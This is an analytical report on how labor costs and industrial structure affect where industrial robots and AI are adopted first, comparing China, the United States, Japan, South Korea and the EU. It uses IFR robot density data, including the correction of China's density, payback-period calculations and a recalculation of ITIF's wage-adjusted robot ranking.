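# How labor costs and industrial structure shape where AI and robots are adopted first

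## The question, the terms and the five economies

Countries adopt robots and artificial intelligence (AI) at different speeds, and a country that leads in one respect often trails in another. In 2024 South Korea had 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, the highest ratio in the world according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that compiles the industry's statistics. China ranked 22nd, with 166, but its factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots that year. The United States builds the leading AI models but ranked eighth in robots per manufacturing worker.

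Wages, ageing, the mix of industries and occupations, management, government policy and the supply of machines all play some part in these differences. Their effects are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A rich country usually has high wages, an old population and a large service sector. Comparing China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe helps because they combine these traits in different ways. Japan, for example, has an old population but cheap factory labor for a rich country.

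### Diffusion and invention

Diffusion means the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and workers. One laboratory can invent a machine or train a model, but diffusion takes many thousands of decisions by people who had no part in the invention. A plant manager weighs the price of a robot arm against the hours it would save, hires an engineer to fit it into the production line, rearranges the work around it and accepts some lost output while the staff learn. Any of these steps can stall. Because machines and software cross borders, firms can adopt technology invented in other countries.

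Japan is the world's dominant maker of industrial robots, but its factories have little more than a third as many per worker as South Korea's.

Measures of diffusion also depend on the denominator. China has the largest operational stock of industrial robots (the number in use at the end of the year), at about 2 million, or 4.5 times Japan's. Its density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, is low, at 166, because it has so many factory workers. These figures imply a manufacturing workforce of about 120 million.

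### Conventional robots, AI software and AI-run robots

A conventional industrial robot is a programmable, multipurpose machine arm or similar device used in production. An engineer sets its path in advance and the robot repeats it, which suits a line where identical parts arrive in the same position all day. The buyer pays most of the cost upfront, for the arm and its installation, and recovers the money over years. Statistics on these robots are fairly good because the International Federation of Robotics gathers them from nearly all suppliers, either directly or through national robotics associations.

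AI software works on text, images, code or data and has no machine body. It includes chatbots and office agents that carry out a series of tasks on a computer. A firm can start with a few subscriptions and cancel them later, so the initial outlay is small, although reorganizing work around the software may cost much more than the license. Estimates of AI software use come largely from surveys, and the adoption rate (the share of workers, firms or people who use a technology) varies widely with the question asked. The rate will be higher if people are asked whether they have ever tried a chatbot than if they are asked whether their firm relies on AI to produce goods or services.

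In AI-run robots, which the industry also calls "physical AI", a trained model chooses the movements instead of a fixed program. The hope is that these robots can handle parts that arrive out of place or rooms that change from day to day. They could then do jobs in which programming every movement by hand costs too much. The boundary with conventional robots is blurred, since an arm controlled by a trained model can still meet the definition of an industrial robot.

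### Labor cost

Labor cost is what an hour of work costs the employer, which is more than the worker earns. *Hourly labour cost in manufacturing*, from Germany's federal statistical office (Destatis), defines it as the sum of direct pay before deductions, the employer's spending on social insurance, and employment taxes net of subsidies. Non-wage costs made up 24.8% of labor costs across the whole EU economy in 2025, ranging from 4.8% in Romania to 32.3% in France, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *EU labour costs climb 4.1% in 2025 amid stark country disparities* (2026).

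Countries can rank differently on direct labor costs than on total labor costs. In WKO's *Arbeitskosten*, a table from the Austrian chamber of commerce, an hour of work outside agriculture cost almost the same in Germany (€43.4) and France (€43.7) in 2024, but direct costs were €33.3 of that in Germany and €29.7 in France. Total cost matters to a firm choosing between a worker and a machine, because a machine that replaces an hour of work saves the employer's contributions as well as the wage.

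The fullest recent international comparison of labor costs in manufacturing alone is *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT). In 2024, an hour of factory work cost $44.16 in the United States ($35.11 of it wages), €48.30 in Germany (€37.10 of it wages) and ¥2,863, or about $19, in Japan.

Exchange rates account for much of Japan's low position. Between 2010 and 2024, hourly labor costs in factories rose by only 2% in Japan, measured in yen, and by 37% in America, measured in dollars. At market exchange rates, JILPT estimates that American labor cost about the same as Japanese labor in 2010 and 2.3 times as much in 2024. Adjusted for purchasing power, the 2024 ratio is about 1.5. Market rates are the better guide when a factory imports a machine. When a Japanese firm buys a Japanese robot in yen, the market-rate gap with America makes the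 firm's potential gain look smaller than it is.

The labor cost of a product depends on how much workers produce as well as what they cost per hour. A worker who costs $40 an hour and makes 20 parts in that time adds $2 of labor cost to each part, while one who costs $10 an hour and makes four adds $2.50. Economists call this labor cost per unit of output the unit labor cost. Schröder (2025), in *The Cost Competitiveness of German Industry in Times of Considerable Uncertainty*, found that German unit labor costs were 22% above the average of 27 other countries in 2024, even though German industry was more productive than average. The Korea Labor Institute, however, advises readers of its yearbook of foreign labor statistics (KLI, 2024) to compare changes in unit labor costs over time rather than levels across countries. Hourly cost is simpler and more directly relevant to the choice between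 a worker and a machine, but it leaves out how much the worker produces.

### Industrial structure

Industrial structure is how a country's jobs and output are divided among industries, occupations and firm sizes. As incomes rise, economic activity tends to shift from farming to industry and then to services, a pattern economists call the Petty–Clark law. This shift has gone further in some rich countries than in others. JILPT singles out Japan, Germany and South Korea as advanced economies where manufacturing still has a relatively large share.

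That share does not by itself raise robot density, which is measured per manufacturing worker. Density depends more on the kinds of factories a country has. South Korea has large electronics and car industries, the two biggest customers for industrial robots.

For AI software, the relevant breakdown is by occupation instead. In 2023, according to KLI, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks made up about 60% of workers in both the United States and Germany, 53% in South Korea and 42% in Japan. Clerks alone were 21% of workers in Japan and 8% in the United States, so Japan has plenty of desk work, but relatively little of it is professional. Craft workers and machine operators were 20% of workers in Japan and 14% in the United States.

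Firm size affects adoption because some costs of installing a machine are no lower for a small firm. A plant with a thousand workers can spread an engineer's fee over far more output than a workshop with five. This makes South Korea a less obvious leader in robot use, because about 23% of its workers are self-employed, run a small business or help in a family one, compared with 6% in the United States. Its robots must therefore be concentrated in a narrower part of the economy than the national average suggests.

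### The five economies in figures

No single source covers all five economies using one definition of labor costs. The Conference Board (2018), an American business research group, ranked countries by hourly manufacturing compensation on a common basis, but its figures are for 2016. For South Korea, the best recent substitute is monthly pay, which excludes employers' social contributions. It was 4.75 million won in 2024 and 4.92 million in 2025, according to *國際勞動統計*, a compilation of international labor statistics by Taiwan's Ministry of Labor.

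An hour of work in German industry costs 43% more than the EU average, according to Destatis figures in *WSM warns*, a trade-press article on a German metalworking association. Given the German figure, the EU average for manufacturing is about €34. For China, the only comparable hourly estimate comes from Intratec, a commercial vendor of cost data. Its *$55-an-Hour Labor Holds Germany at 21st of 33 in Industrial Competitiveness* (2026) puts the German cost at about $55 an hour, more than eight times the Chinese cost, which implies less than $7 for China.

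Dollar figures for 2024 in the table use that year's average exchange rates.

| Economy | Hourly labor cost in manufacturing | Manufacturing's share of employment | Manufacturing's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Under $7 (2025 review, vendor estimate; Intratec) | No comparable share; about 120 million workers (2024, implied by International Federation of Robotics figures) | 30.1%, including mining and energy (2024; JILPT) |
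| United States | $44.16 (first quarter of 2024; JILPT) | 10.0% (2023; KLI) | 11.1% (2021; JILPT) |
| Japan | ¥2,863, about $19 (2024; JILPT) | 15.6% (2021; KLI) | 19.0% (2024; JILPT) |
| South Korea | No hourly figure; pay of 4.75 million won a month, about $3,500 (2024; Taiwan's Ministry of Labor) | 15.6% (2023; KLI) | 28.7% (2024; JILPT) |
| Germany | €48.30, about $52 (2024; JILPT) | 18.3% (2023; KLI) | 19.9% (2024; JILPT) |
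| EU | About €34, or $37 (2024, derived from JILPT and *WSM warns*) | No EU average; 11.1% in France to 18.3% in Germany and Italy (2023; KLI) | No EU average; 10.7% in France to 19.9% in Germany (2024; JILPT) |

The Japanese labor cost in the table is probably too low. Japan last surveyed non-wage costs in 2021, and JILPT estimates the later years. Between 2021 and 2024, hourly wages in Japanese manufacturing rose by 7%, but the estimated labor cost rose by less than 2%. If labor costs had kept pace with wages, the 2024 figure would be about ¥3,020, or $20, and Japan's rank would be the same. The European and American figures are not strictly comparable, because the European ones cover firms with ten or more workers and the American ones cover firms of every size.

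China's share of output looks higher than South Korea's only because it includes mining and energy. Adding those industries to the Korean figure gives 31.4%, slightly above China's.

South Korea also has an unusually large gap between manufacturing's share of jobs, which is under 16%, and its share of output, which is almost 29%. A Korean manufacturing worker therefore accounts for nearly twice as much output as the average Korean worker. In Germany the two shares are close. Heavy use of machinery could explain the Korean gap, but so could an unproductive service sector, and the shares alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

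Monthly manufacturing wages in 2022 were $5,548 in Germany, $5,458 in the United States, $3,394 in South Korea and $2,975 in Japan, according to JILPT, though national definitions differ somewhat. The gap between South Korea and Japan has since grown. *Higher Wages Than Japan and Taiwan* (2025), an editorial in the South Korean newspaper Financial News, describes pay in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as similar or only slightly apart a decade earlier and treats the present gap as a threat to Korean exporters.

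### Why Chinese wage figures are weak

The usual figure for Chinese factory pay, 8,966 yuan a month in 2024 (about $1,250), covers only "urban non-private units", which are mainly state-owned, foreign-invested and larger incorporated employers. China publishes a separate, lower average for urban private firms, and neither average includes the self-employed. Many small factories and workshops are private, so the 8,966 yuan figure overstates what a typical Chinese factory worker earns. It also excludes employers' social contributions, an omission that tends to understate labor cost.

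A worker on the headline wage who put in 200 hours a month would earn a little over $6 an hour before any contributions. Intratec's ceiling of $7 for the full cost is therefore plausible, but it leaves little room for contributions unless average pay is lower than the headline wage. The figure could be off by a dollar or two either way, and China would still have by far the cheapest labor of the five economies.

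The trend in Chinese manufacturing pay is more certain than its level. In the series that Taiwan's Ministry of Labor reproduces, pay in non-private manufacturing in China more than doubled between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts are also uncertain, and the IFR's robot density figure for China uses updated official labor-market data.

### Two predictions

Wage differences are the simplest explanation for uneven adoption, but they fit the robot counts poorly. A machine that saves an hour of work saves more money where the hour costs more, so, other things being equal, high-wage countries should automate first. Based on the wages in the table, Germany and the United States should lead, Japan should follow well behind and China should come last. In fact, South Korea is far ahead of Germany despite lower wages, and China installs more than half of the world's new robots.

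A defender of the wage account can reply that wage growth matters as well as wage levels, because a firm buying a machine that will last ten years has to guess what labor will cost by the end of that time. Pay in China has doubled in a decade. A defender can also reply that machines cost more in some places than in others, and a cheap robot can pay for itself even where wages are low.

The competing account is that industrial structure determines where each technology is adopted first. Conventional robots should go first to countries that make cars and electronics, and AI software to countries with many professionals and office workers. This fits South Korea's lead in robots and the expectation that AI software would have more uses in the United States than in Japan. The account is less useful for explaining why countries with a similar mix of jobs adopt at different speeds, as the United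 States and Germany might with AI software.

Both explanations can be true at once, and national averages cannot separate their effects because the industries that use the most robots often pay well. Comparisons within one industry work better. If car plants in a high-wage country use more robots than car plants in a low-wage one, the mix of industries cannot explain the difference.

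## How many robots each country uses

To decide whether wages or industrial structure better explains robot use, economists need a dependable count of robots in each country, and most take it from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR's robot counts are fairly reliable, but the employment figures it uses to calculate robots per worker have been less so. Until April 2026, those employment figures made China look more automated than Germany or Japan.

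### How the IFR counts

*Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) traces the data back to a United Nations commission that began collecting robot statistics in 1973 and handed the work to the IFR between 2003 and 2005. The IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, which requires an industrial robot to be multipurpose and programmable in at least three axes. A welding arm is multipurpose because an engineer can reprogram it to paint. Conveyors and knitting machines do only one thing, so they are not counted. The IFR also leaves out equipment that serves one particular machine or system, such as automated warehouse storage and the devices that handle computer chips.

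Robot suppliers report their figures voluntarily, and Jurkat and colleagues put the coverage at more than 90% of the world market. The suppliers are members of the federation, which exists partly to promote robots. Its president, Jane Heffner, is a global vice president at Teradyne Robotics (Popa, 2026, *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%*). Some caution about the federation's commentary is therefore sensible.

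Installations, the number of new robots in a year, are the figure closest to what suppliers observe. The IFR estimates the year-end stock from past installations and an assumption about how long robots last. Jurkat and colleagues found that the published stocks imply that 4% to 7% of robots are retired each year. Density, the number of robots relative to employment, is affected by errors in both the stock and the employment statistics.

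### Three rankings

Factories around the world installed 603,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which summarizes the World Robotics 2026 report. American installations rose by 12% while Japanese ones fell by 19%, so the United States passed Japan to become the second-largest market. EU installations fell by 11%. IFR's *Germany Installed 41 Percent of the EU's Industrial Robots* (2026) reports 24,842 installations in Germany, which at 41% of the EU total implies about 60,600 for the EU.

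Robot installations in China grew by 20% in 2025, faster than the federation had expected. In *World Robotics 2025*, Müller (2025) had judged growth of about 10% achievable in China and forecast 575,000 installations worldwide for the year.

IFR published the 2025 robot densities on November 12, 2026, in *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The trade publications Interempresas and Evertiq reported the country figures in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). In the table, the robot stocks for China, Japan and the world come from Müller. Those for the United States, South Korea and Germany are estimates based on the rounded shares of the world total in Scheuter's *Foreword* to the report (2025).

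| Economy | Stock, end of 2024 | Installations, 2024 | Installations, 2025 | Density, 2024 | Density, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,027,190 | 295,045 | 354,000 | 166 | 193 |
| United States | about 392,000 | 34,164 | almost 38,500 | 307 | 323 |
| Japan | 450,530 | 44,453 | 36,219 | 446 | 452 |
| South Korea | about 392,000 | 30,596 | 30,000 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Germany | about 280,000 | 26,982 | 24,842 | 449 | 469 |
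| EU | no figure | 67,819 | about 60,600 | 231 | 240 |
| World | 4,663,698 | 542,076 | 603,000 | 132 | 152 |

Ranking the five countries by robot density almost reverses their order by installations. China is first in installations and last in density, and the United States is second in installations and fourth in density. Much of this is due to the size of each country's manufacturing workforce. Singapore has so few manufacturing workers that even a small stock of robots gives it a density of 873 per 10,000 workers.

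Countries rank differently again by stock, the number of robots in use, because stock reflects years of past buying. Japan still has the second-largest stock although it is now the third-largest buyer. South Korea and the United States have about the same number of robots, but South Korea has about a quarter as many factory workers by the IFR's count.

### China's fall from third place to twenty-second

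In November 2024, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) that China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023. China ranked third in the world, ahead of Germany at 429, Japan at 419 and the United States at 295. The next edition put China at 567 for 2024, as Scheuter reported. In April 2026, the IFR revised the 2024 figure to 166, and China dropped to 22nd place. The IFR still counted about 2 million robots in China, so the revision came from a higher count of workers.

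*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, calculates the workforce behind a density figure by dividing the robot stock by the density and multiplying by 10,000. This gives 12.9 million workers for the United States in 2023, in line with the official payroll count, and 10.1 million for Japan in 2024, close to the OECD's 10.5 million. For China in 2023, 1.76 million robots at a density of 470 imply only about 37 million workers, a number that the IFR's president at the time had also used in public. China's 2023 census, however, found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people in the sector.

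The 37 million figure probably came from the line in China's statistical yearbook for "urban non-private units", which excludes private and rural firms. The same category makes the headline Chinese factory wage unrepresentative. It dates from the planned economy, when China had few private manufacturers. The IFR was thus dividing the robots in all of China's factories by the workers in about a third of them.

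ameliakmichael had to infer this, since the full IFR report is behind a paywall, but the figure for the following year supports the inference. The yearbook line stood at 35,778,000 workers in 2023. Dividing the 2024 stock of 2,027,190 robots by that number gives 566.6 per 10,000, and the IFR published 567. So close a match suggests that the federation combined the 2024 robots with the previous year's headcount.

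The same arithmetic indicates that the new count includes the self-employed. A stock of 2,027,190 robots and a density of 166 per 10,000 workers imply about 122 million workers, within 1% of the census total of 123 million, which includes the self-employed. Interempresas names the National Economic Census, run by China's National Bureau of Statistics, as the basis of the 2025 figure.

The figures of 470 and 166 are not directly comparable, because 470 is for 2023 and 166 is for 2024. The IFR reported that China's density rose by 17% in 2024 on the new basis, which implies a 2023 figure of about 142. The revision therefore cut the 2023 density from 470 to about 142 and the 2024 density from 567 to 166. China's actual robot use grew quickly throughout.

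ameliakmichael's own estimate was 167, and in an update to the post, ameliakmichael welcomed the IFR's 166 as nearly the same. The closeness is a coincidence, because the 167 is for 2023 and leaves out the self-employed, while the 166 is for 2024 and appears to include them.

China's self-employed workers should arguably be left out, because the American payroll count excludes the self-employed. Counting only China's 105 million employees would raise its 2025 density from 193 to about 225, still well below the American 323 and a little below the EU's 240.

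China has so many factory workers that the correction also lowered the global average for 2024, from 177 to 132. The two averages imply worker counts that differ by about 90 million, and the Chinese revision alone accounts for about 86 million of that. Asia's average, which had been well above Europe's 148, fell from 204 to 131.

The industry was mostly relieved to have better data but warned against reading too much into China's new rank. In *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, Demaitre (2026) quotes Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, a North American trade group, who expected China to advance quickly at its present pace. China rose to 19th in the 2025 figures, which supports his expectation so far. If China and the United States both kept up their latest percentage growth in density, China would pass the United States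 in about five years. If each kept adding the same number of robots per 10,000 workers as in 2025, it would take about twelve years. China would pass the EU average within three years either way.

### South Korea's unexplained drop

South Korea's robot density fell from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, and neither Interempresas nor Evertiq gives a reason. A real fall in robot use is unlikely. The 2024 figures imply about 3.2 million manufacturing workers. With that workforce, a density of 1,066 would mean about 342,000 robots, 50,000 fewer than the year before. South Korean factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025, so they would have had to retire about 80,000 that year, a fifth of their stock.

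A change in the statistics is the more plausible explanation. If the number of robots held steady, the IFR must now be calculating density with a workforce of about 3.7 million. It could also have revised its robot count. Either way, South Korea still leads, with more than twice Germany's density, but its earlier figure of 1,220 and the growth rates calculated up to that figure are less reliable than the 2025 figure.

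### Installations per worker

Robot density reflects many years of buying. Dividing a single year's installations by the number of manufacturing workers shows which countries are now buying the most robots per worker. The IFR does not publish its workforce figures in its press releases, but they can be calculated from the 2024 robot stocks and densities. The table uses these 2024 workforce figures for both years.

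| Economy | Implied manufacturing workforce, 2024 | Installations per 10,000 workers, 2024 | Installations per 10,000 workers, 2025 | Change in density, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 122 million | 24 | 29 | +27 |
| United States | 12.8 million | 27 | 30 | +16 |
| Japan | 10.1 million | 44 | 36 | +6 |
| Germany | 6.2 million | 43 | 40 | +20 |
| South Korea | 3.2 million | 95 | 93 | −154 |

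China and the United States each installed close to 30 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025, fewer than Japan, Germany and South Korea. If South Korea had 3.7 million workers, its figure would be about 80, still twice Germany's. With the old headcount of Chinese workers, China's figure would be about 99, the highest of the five countries.

Whether China ranks above the United States depends on whether China's self-employed are included. Excluding them puts China's figure at about 34, above the American figure and just below Japan's. Either way, the similarity between China and the United States is striking, because an hour of factory labor in China costs less than a sixth of what it costs in the United States.

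The EU's installation rate can only be estimated, because the available totals include a robot stock for Europe but not for the EU. About 80% of European installations in 2024 were in the EU. If the EU has a similar share of Europe's 821,384 robots, its factories installed about 20 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025, fewer than factories in China or the United States. Germany, the EU's largest manufacturer, installed robots at twice that rate.

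New robots often replace old ones, and the last column of the table shows roughly how often. China installed 29 robots per 10,000 workers and its density rose by 27, so nearly all of its purchases added to the stock. Japan installed 36 but its density rose by only 6, so most of its purchases probably replaced machines that the IFR assumes have reached the end of their lives. In Germany and the United States, about half of the new robots were additions. The comparison is approximate because density also changes when the workforce grows or shrinks, and it is useless for South Korea because of the apparent change of method.

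Samantha Mou, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, told Demaitre that dense markets expand more slowly than sparse ones. Growth in robot density fits this pattern, at about 16% in China in 2025, 5% in the United States, 4% in Germany and 1% in Japan. German factories still buy more robots per worker than Chinese ones, but much of that spending maintains their existing level of automation.

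Figures for a single year can also be misleading. Japan's fell from 44 to 36 in twelve months, and the IFR expects no major recovery soon. South Korea has installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, but the IFR expects new investment by carmakers to take effect in 2027 and 2028, which could raise that number.

### What density cannot show

Robot density counts machines, so a small arm that places components on a circuit board counts the same as a large one that lifts car bodies. It also doesn't show who made them. NewsTomato's *로봇 강국 '민낯'…쓰는 건 '1등', 경쟁력은 '꼴찌'* (2026) reports a comparison by the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a state research body, which scored six countries on the competitiveness of their industrial robot makers in 2025. South Korea came last with 72.9 points, behind Japan (95.5), Germany (88.4), the United States (80.6), Switzerland (79.5) and China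 (79.4). South Korea has the most robots per worker but makes only about 44% of the core robot components at home.

The IFR calculates the stock using an assumed working life for each robot, so a robot in a plant that has closed or cut its hours can stay in the figures until that period ends. A robot that works three shifts a day also counts the same as one that works a few hours a week. Countries with the same robot density could therefore get very different amounts of work from their robots. The difference would probably be largest where an industry had bought many robots and then lost orders.

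Jurkat and colleagues advise treating the robot count as a proxy for automation in general, because it omits many machines. A textile mill full of automatic looms may have no industrial robots. A chip plant can be largely automated and still have a modest robot density, since much of its handling equipment serves a single purpose and so isn't counted.

Firms also use robots unevenly, which a national average doesn't show. Müller notes that the share of companies with any robots is still fairly small, and that smaller firms often lack the engineers or the access to specialist installers (system integrators) needed to use them. According to the IFR, China would need robots in rural regions as well as in its manufacturing hubs to reach a high national density. A density of 193 is therefore consistent with some highly automated coastal factories and many workshops with no robots.

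Finally, density can rise without anyone buying a robot. A factory with 300 robots and 10,000 workers has a density of 300. If it lays off 1,000 workers and keeps all its robots, its density rises to 333. A country whose manufacturing workforce is shrinking will therefore seem to automate faster than it is adding robots. This matters for Japan and Germany, where ageing is expected to reduce the supply of factory workers.

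## When a machine costs less than a worker

Chinese and American factories buy robots at a similar rate per worker, even though labor costs much more in the United States. How surprising this is depends on how much wages should affect a firm's choice between a worker and a machine. Economists have a model of that choice, but managers more often use the payback period, the time a machine takes to save as much money as it cost.

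The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favors government support for robot adoption, uses payback periods to estimate how many robots each country should have at its wage level. Its best-known result is the wage-adjusted ratio in the title of *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023). The ratio depends on the old count of Chinese factory workers, which was much too low, and on the assumption that robot use should rise in proportion to wages.

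### The adoption threshold

Task-based models of automation divide production into tasks, such as welding a seam or loading a press, and compare the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine for each one. The economist Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) built on it to study industrial robots.

The condition for automating a task has three terms. W is the hourly wage of the production workers who do the task, and P is the hourly price of renting a machine. A is a worker's productivity relative to the machine's, so if one machine does the work of two people, A is 0.5. Paying people to produce as much as the machine does in an hour costs W/A, or two hours' wages in this example. The firm automates if a machine can do the task and W/A is greater than P.

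Factories usually buy robots instead of renting them, but the purchase price can be converted to an hourly cost. Suppose a robot system costs $250,000, runs 4,000 hours a year (two shifts) and lasts ten years, and the firm borrows the money at 6%. The repayments come to about $34,000 a year, or $8.50 for each hour of operation. If the system does the work of 1.8 people, the firm saves money when a worker costs more than about $4.70 an hour. Labor costs more than that in four of the five economies, and probably in China too, although maintenance, power and programming would raise the threshold somewhat.

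The threshold also depends heavily on how much work the robot does. If the same system runs only one shift, its hourly price doubles and the threshold rises to about $9.40, above Chinese labor costs. If it also replaces one worker instead of two, the threshold is about $19, roughly the cost of an hour of factory labor in Japan. The same robot can therefore be worth buying for a big car plant but not for a small workshop that pays the same wage.

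Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the saving from automation with this formula:

π = 1/(1 − ζ) × [1 − (A × P/W)^(1 − ζ)]

Here π (pi) is the proportional fall in cost when a machine takes over a task from a worker, and A × P/W is the machine's cost divided by the cost of getting the same work from people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, ζ (zeta), is how easily the firm can do more of one task and less of another when their costs change.

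When ζ is 0, the firm must perform its tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to 1 − A × P/W. A machine that costs half as much as the workers it replaces then saves 50%. When ζ is 0.5, the same machine saves about 59%, because the firm can use more of the task that has become cheaper. When ζ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined and a logarithm replaces it. For any ζ, the saving is positive only if W/A exceeds P.

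In the model, firms in an industry use no machines until wages pass the threshold. Above it, they use machines for every task that existing technology can handle, so a further rise in wages increases the saving but not the number of automated tasks. More automation then requires better machines, although Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that high wages also give machine makers a reason to develop them. If robot use rises gradually with wages across a whole economy, that is because industries and tasks have different thresholds.

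### Payback for one robot system

The payback calculation leaves out interest and the machine's working life. ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018) took its version from an online calculator by the robot supplier RobotWorx. The system costs $250,000 and runs two shifts a day, five days a week, 50 weeks a year. It replaces two operators per shift, but the firm keeps 10% of that labor to run the system. The formula is:

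payback in months = 12 × system cost ÷ (workers replaced × hours per worker per year × hourly labor cost)

Two operators on each of two shifts make four workers, or 3.6 after subtracting 10%. At 2,000 hours a year each, the firm saves 7,200 hours of labor. JILPT's *Labour costs, manufacturing* (2026) gives a U.S. labor cost of $44.16 an hour in 2024, so the firm saves about $318,000 a year and recovers its $250,000 in a little over nine months.

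| Economy | Hourly labor cost in manufacturing | Labor cost saved per year | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $52 | about $375,000 | 8 months |
| United States | $44 | about $318,000 | 9 months |
| EU | $37 | about $266,000 | 11 months |
| South Korea | about $25 (estimate) | about $180,000 | 17 months |
| Japan | $19 | about $136,000 | 22 months |
| China | under $7 | about $50,000 at most | 60 months or more |

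The South Korean labor cost is a rough estimate. Average factory pay of about $3,500 a month in 2024 is about $21 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, and adding a fifth for employers' social contributions and severance pay gives $25, about 30% more than the Japanese figure. The Korea Employers Federation (KEF), a business lobby with an interest in portraying Korean wages as high, similarly put Korean manufacturing wages more than 25% above those in Japan and Taiwan, according to Asia Business Daily's *KEF*.

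The Chinese figure is Intratec's rough estimate. At $5 an hour the payback period would be 83 months, and at $8 it would be 52.

A firm that wants to recover its money within two years would buy this system in all of these economies except China, while a firm willing to wait the machine's full ten-year life would buy it in all of them. Requiring a short payback period is therefore a stricter test than the threshold, and how long managers will wait may vary between countries as much as wages do.

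The table also assumes that the system costs the same and replaces the same number of workers everywhere. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold. Where workers have less equipment and produce less per hour, one robot can replace more of them, which lowers A in the threshold model. If the system replaced three Chinese operators per shift instead of two, the payback period would fall from 60 months to 40. If it also cost half as much in China, the period would be 20 months, shorter than Japan's.

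### ITIF's "expected" density

ITIF used payback periods to calculate an "expected" robot density for 27 countries. It divided the 2017 world average of 85 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers by the ratio of each country's payback period to the sample average. A country where robots pay for themselves in half the average time therefore has an expected density of twice the world average.

ITIF's written description of the last steps is garbled, but its South Korean example shows the calculation. South Korea's payback period was 15 months, or 0.41 times the sample average. Dividing 85 by 0.41 gives an expected density of about 207. The actual density was 710, or 3.4 times as high, which ITIF described as 2.4 times "more" than expected because it counted only the excess.

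The 15-month payback period is slightly too short. ITIF put annual compensation in South Korea at $45,960, which is 2,000 hours at the $22.98 an hour reported in The Conference Board's *International Comparisons of Hourly Compensation Costs in Manufacturing, 2016*. Under ITIF's stated assumptions, that compensation gives a payback period of 18 months, or 16 if the firm keeps none of the operators.

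The error hardly matters, because the robot's price, the number of shifts and the number of workers replaced all cancel out when ITIF divides one country's payback period by the average, leaving only wages. The rule therefore means that a country's number of robots per worker should be proportional to its pay. The Korean example implies about 4.5 robots per 10,000 workers for every $1,000 of annual compensation.

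Applying that ratio to the Conference Board's figures for Japan gives an expected density of 239. The actual density of 308 was 29% higher, close to the 27% ITIF reported. For the United States, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 43%, compared with ITIF's 49%.

South Korea came first in the 2017 ranking, followed by Singapore, Thailand, China and Taiwan. Japan was seventh. China had 153% more robots than expected. Most European countries were below their expected robot density, Germany by 18%, Finland by 65% and Switzerland by 84%.

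### China with the right number of workers

According to ITIF, China had risen to first by 2021 with 8 times its expected number of robots, ahead of South Korea with 4.8 times. The United States had 70% of its expected number. The 12-to-1 ratio comes from dividing 8 by 0.7, which gives 11.4, allowing for rounding.

The calculation used a robot density of 274 for the United States and 322 for China. IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) had published the Chinese figure, along with a world average of 141. China's density was only 18% higher, so the rest of the 12-to-1 ratio came from the wage adjustment. A ratio of 12 required Chinese labor to cost about a tenth as much as American labor, or roughly $4 an hour.

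The IFR's press releases do not give a corrected figure for China's robot density in 2021, but it can be estimated from the corrections for 2020 and 2023. Interempresas reports that China's density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, to 193, which implies about 78 in 2020. The IFR originally reported 246 for that year, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robot Density Nearly Doubled Globally in the Past 5 Years*. The corrected figure is 32% of the original for 2020 and 30% for 2023. Applying about 31% to the original 2021 figure of 322 gives a density of about 100.

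China had 100 robots per 10,000 workers in 2021, about a third of the American density. With that figure, the wage-adjusted ratio of 12 to 1 falls to about 3.7 to 1.

Recalculating the other figure, 8 times the expected number, also requires correcting the world average, which was too high because of the missing Chinese workers. The correction cut the 2024 average by about a quarter, and a proportional cut would lower the 2021 average from 141 to about 105. This reduces every country's expected density, so every country except China looks better than it did in ITIF's ranking.

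| Economy | Actual density as a multiple of expected, 2021 (ITIF) | Recalculated with the corrected Chinese workforce |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 3.3 |
| South Korea | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Taiwan | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Singapore | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| United States | 0.7 | 0.9 |

China falls from first place to fourth at best. The United States, which ITIF presented as a laggard, comes within about 6% of its expected density.

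China's remaining excess could be larger than 3.3, because the workers missing from the old count probably earn less than those in it. Many of them work in small private firms. Including them would lower the average wage, which would lengthen the payback period for a robot and reduce the number of robots expected in China under ITIF's rule.

The size of this effect depends on how much less these workers earn. If the 70% of workers missing from the old count earned 60% as much as the rest, the average wage would be 28% lower, and China's ratio to the United States would rise from 3.7 to 5.2. The ratio would return to the original 12 only if those workers earned almost nothing.

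But ITIF may already have used a low wage. Its result implies a wage of $4 an hour in 2021, well below the headline Chinese factory wage of a little over $6 an hour in 2024. If ITIF's figure already reflected pay in private firms, lowering it again would count the same effect twice.

The same calculation with newer data avoids some of this guesswork. The table divides each country's density by its labor cost, both relative to the United States, so the sample average cancels out.

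| Economy | Robot density, 2025 | Labor cost, 2024 (US = 1) | Wage-adjusted density (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | about 0.57 | 5.8 |
| China | 193 | under 0.16 | 3.8 or more |
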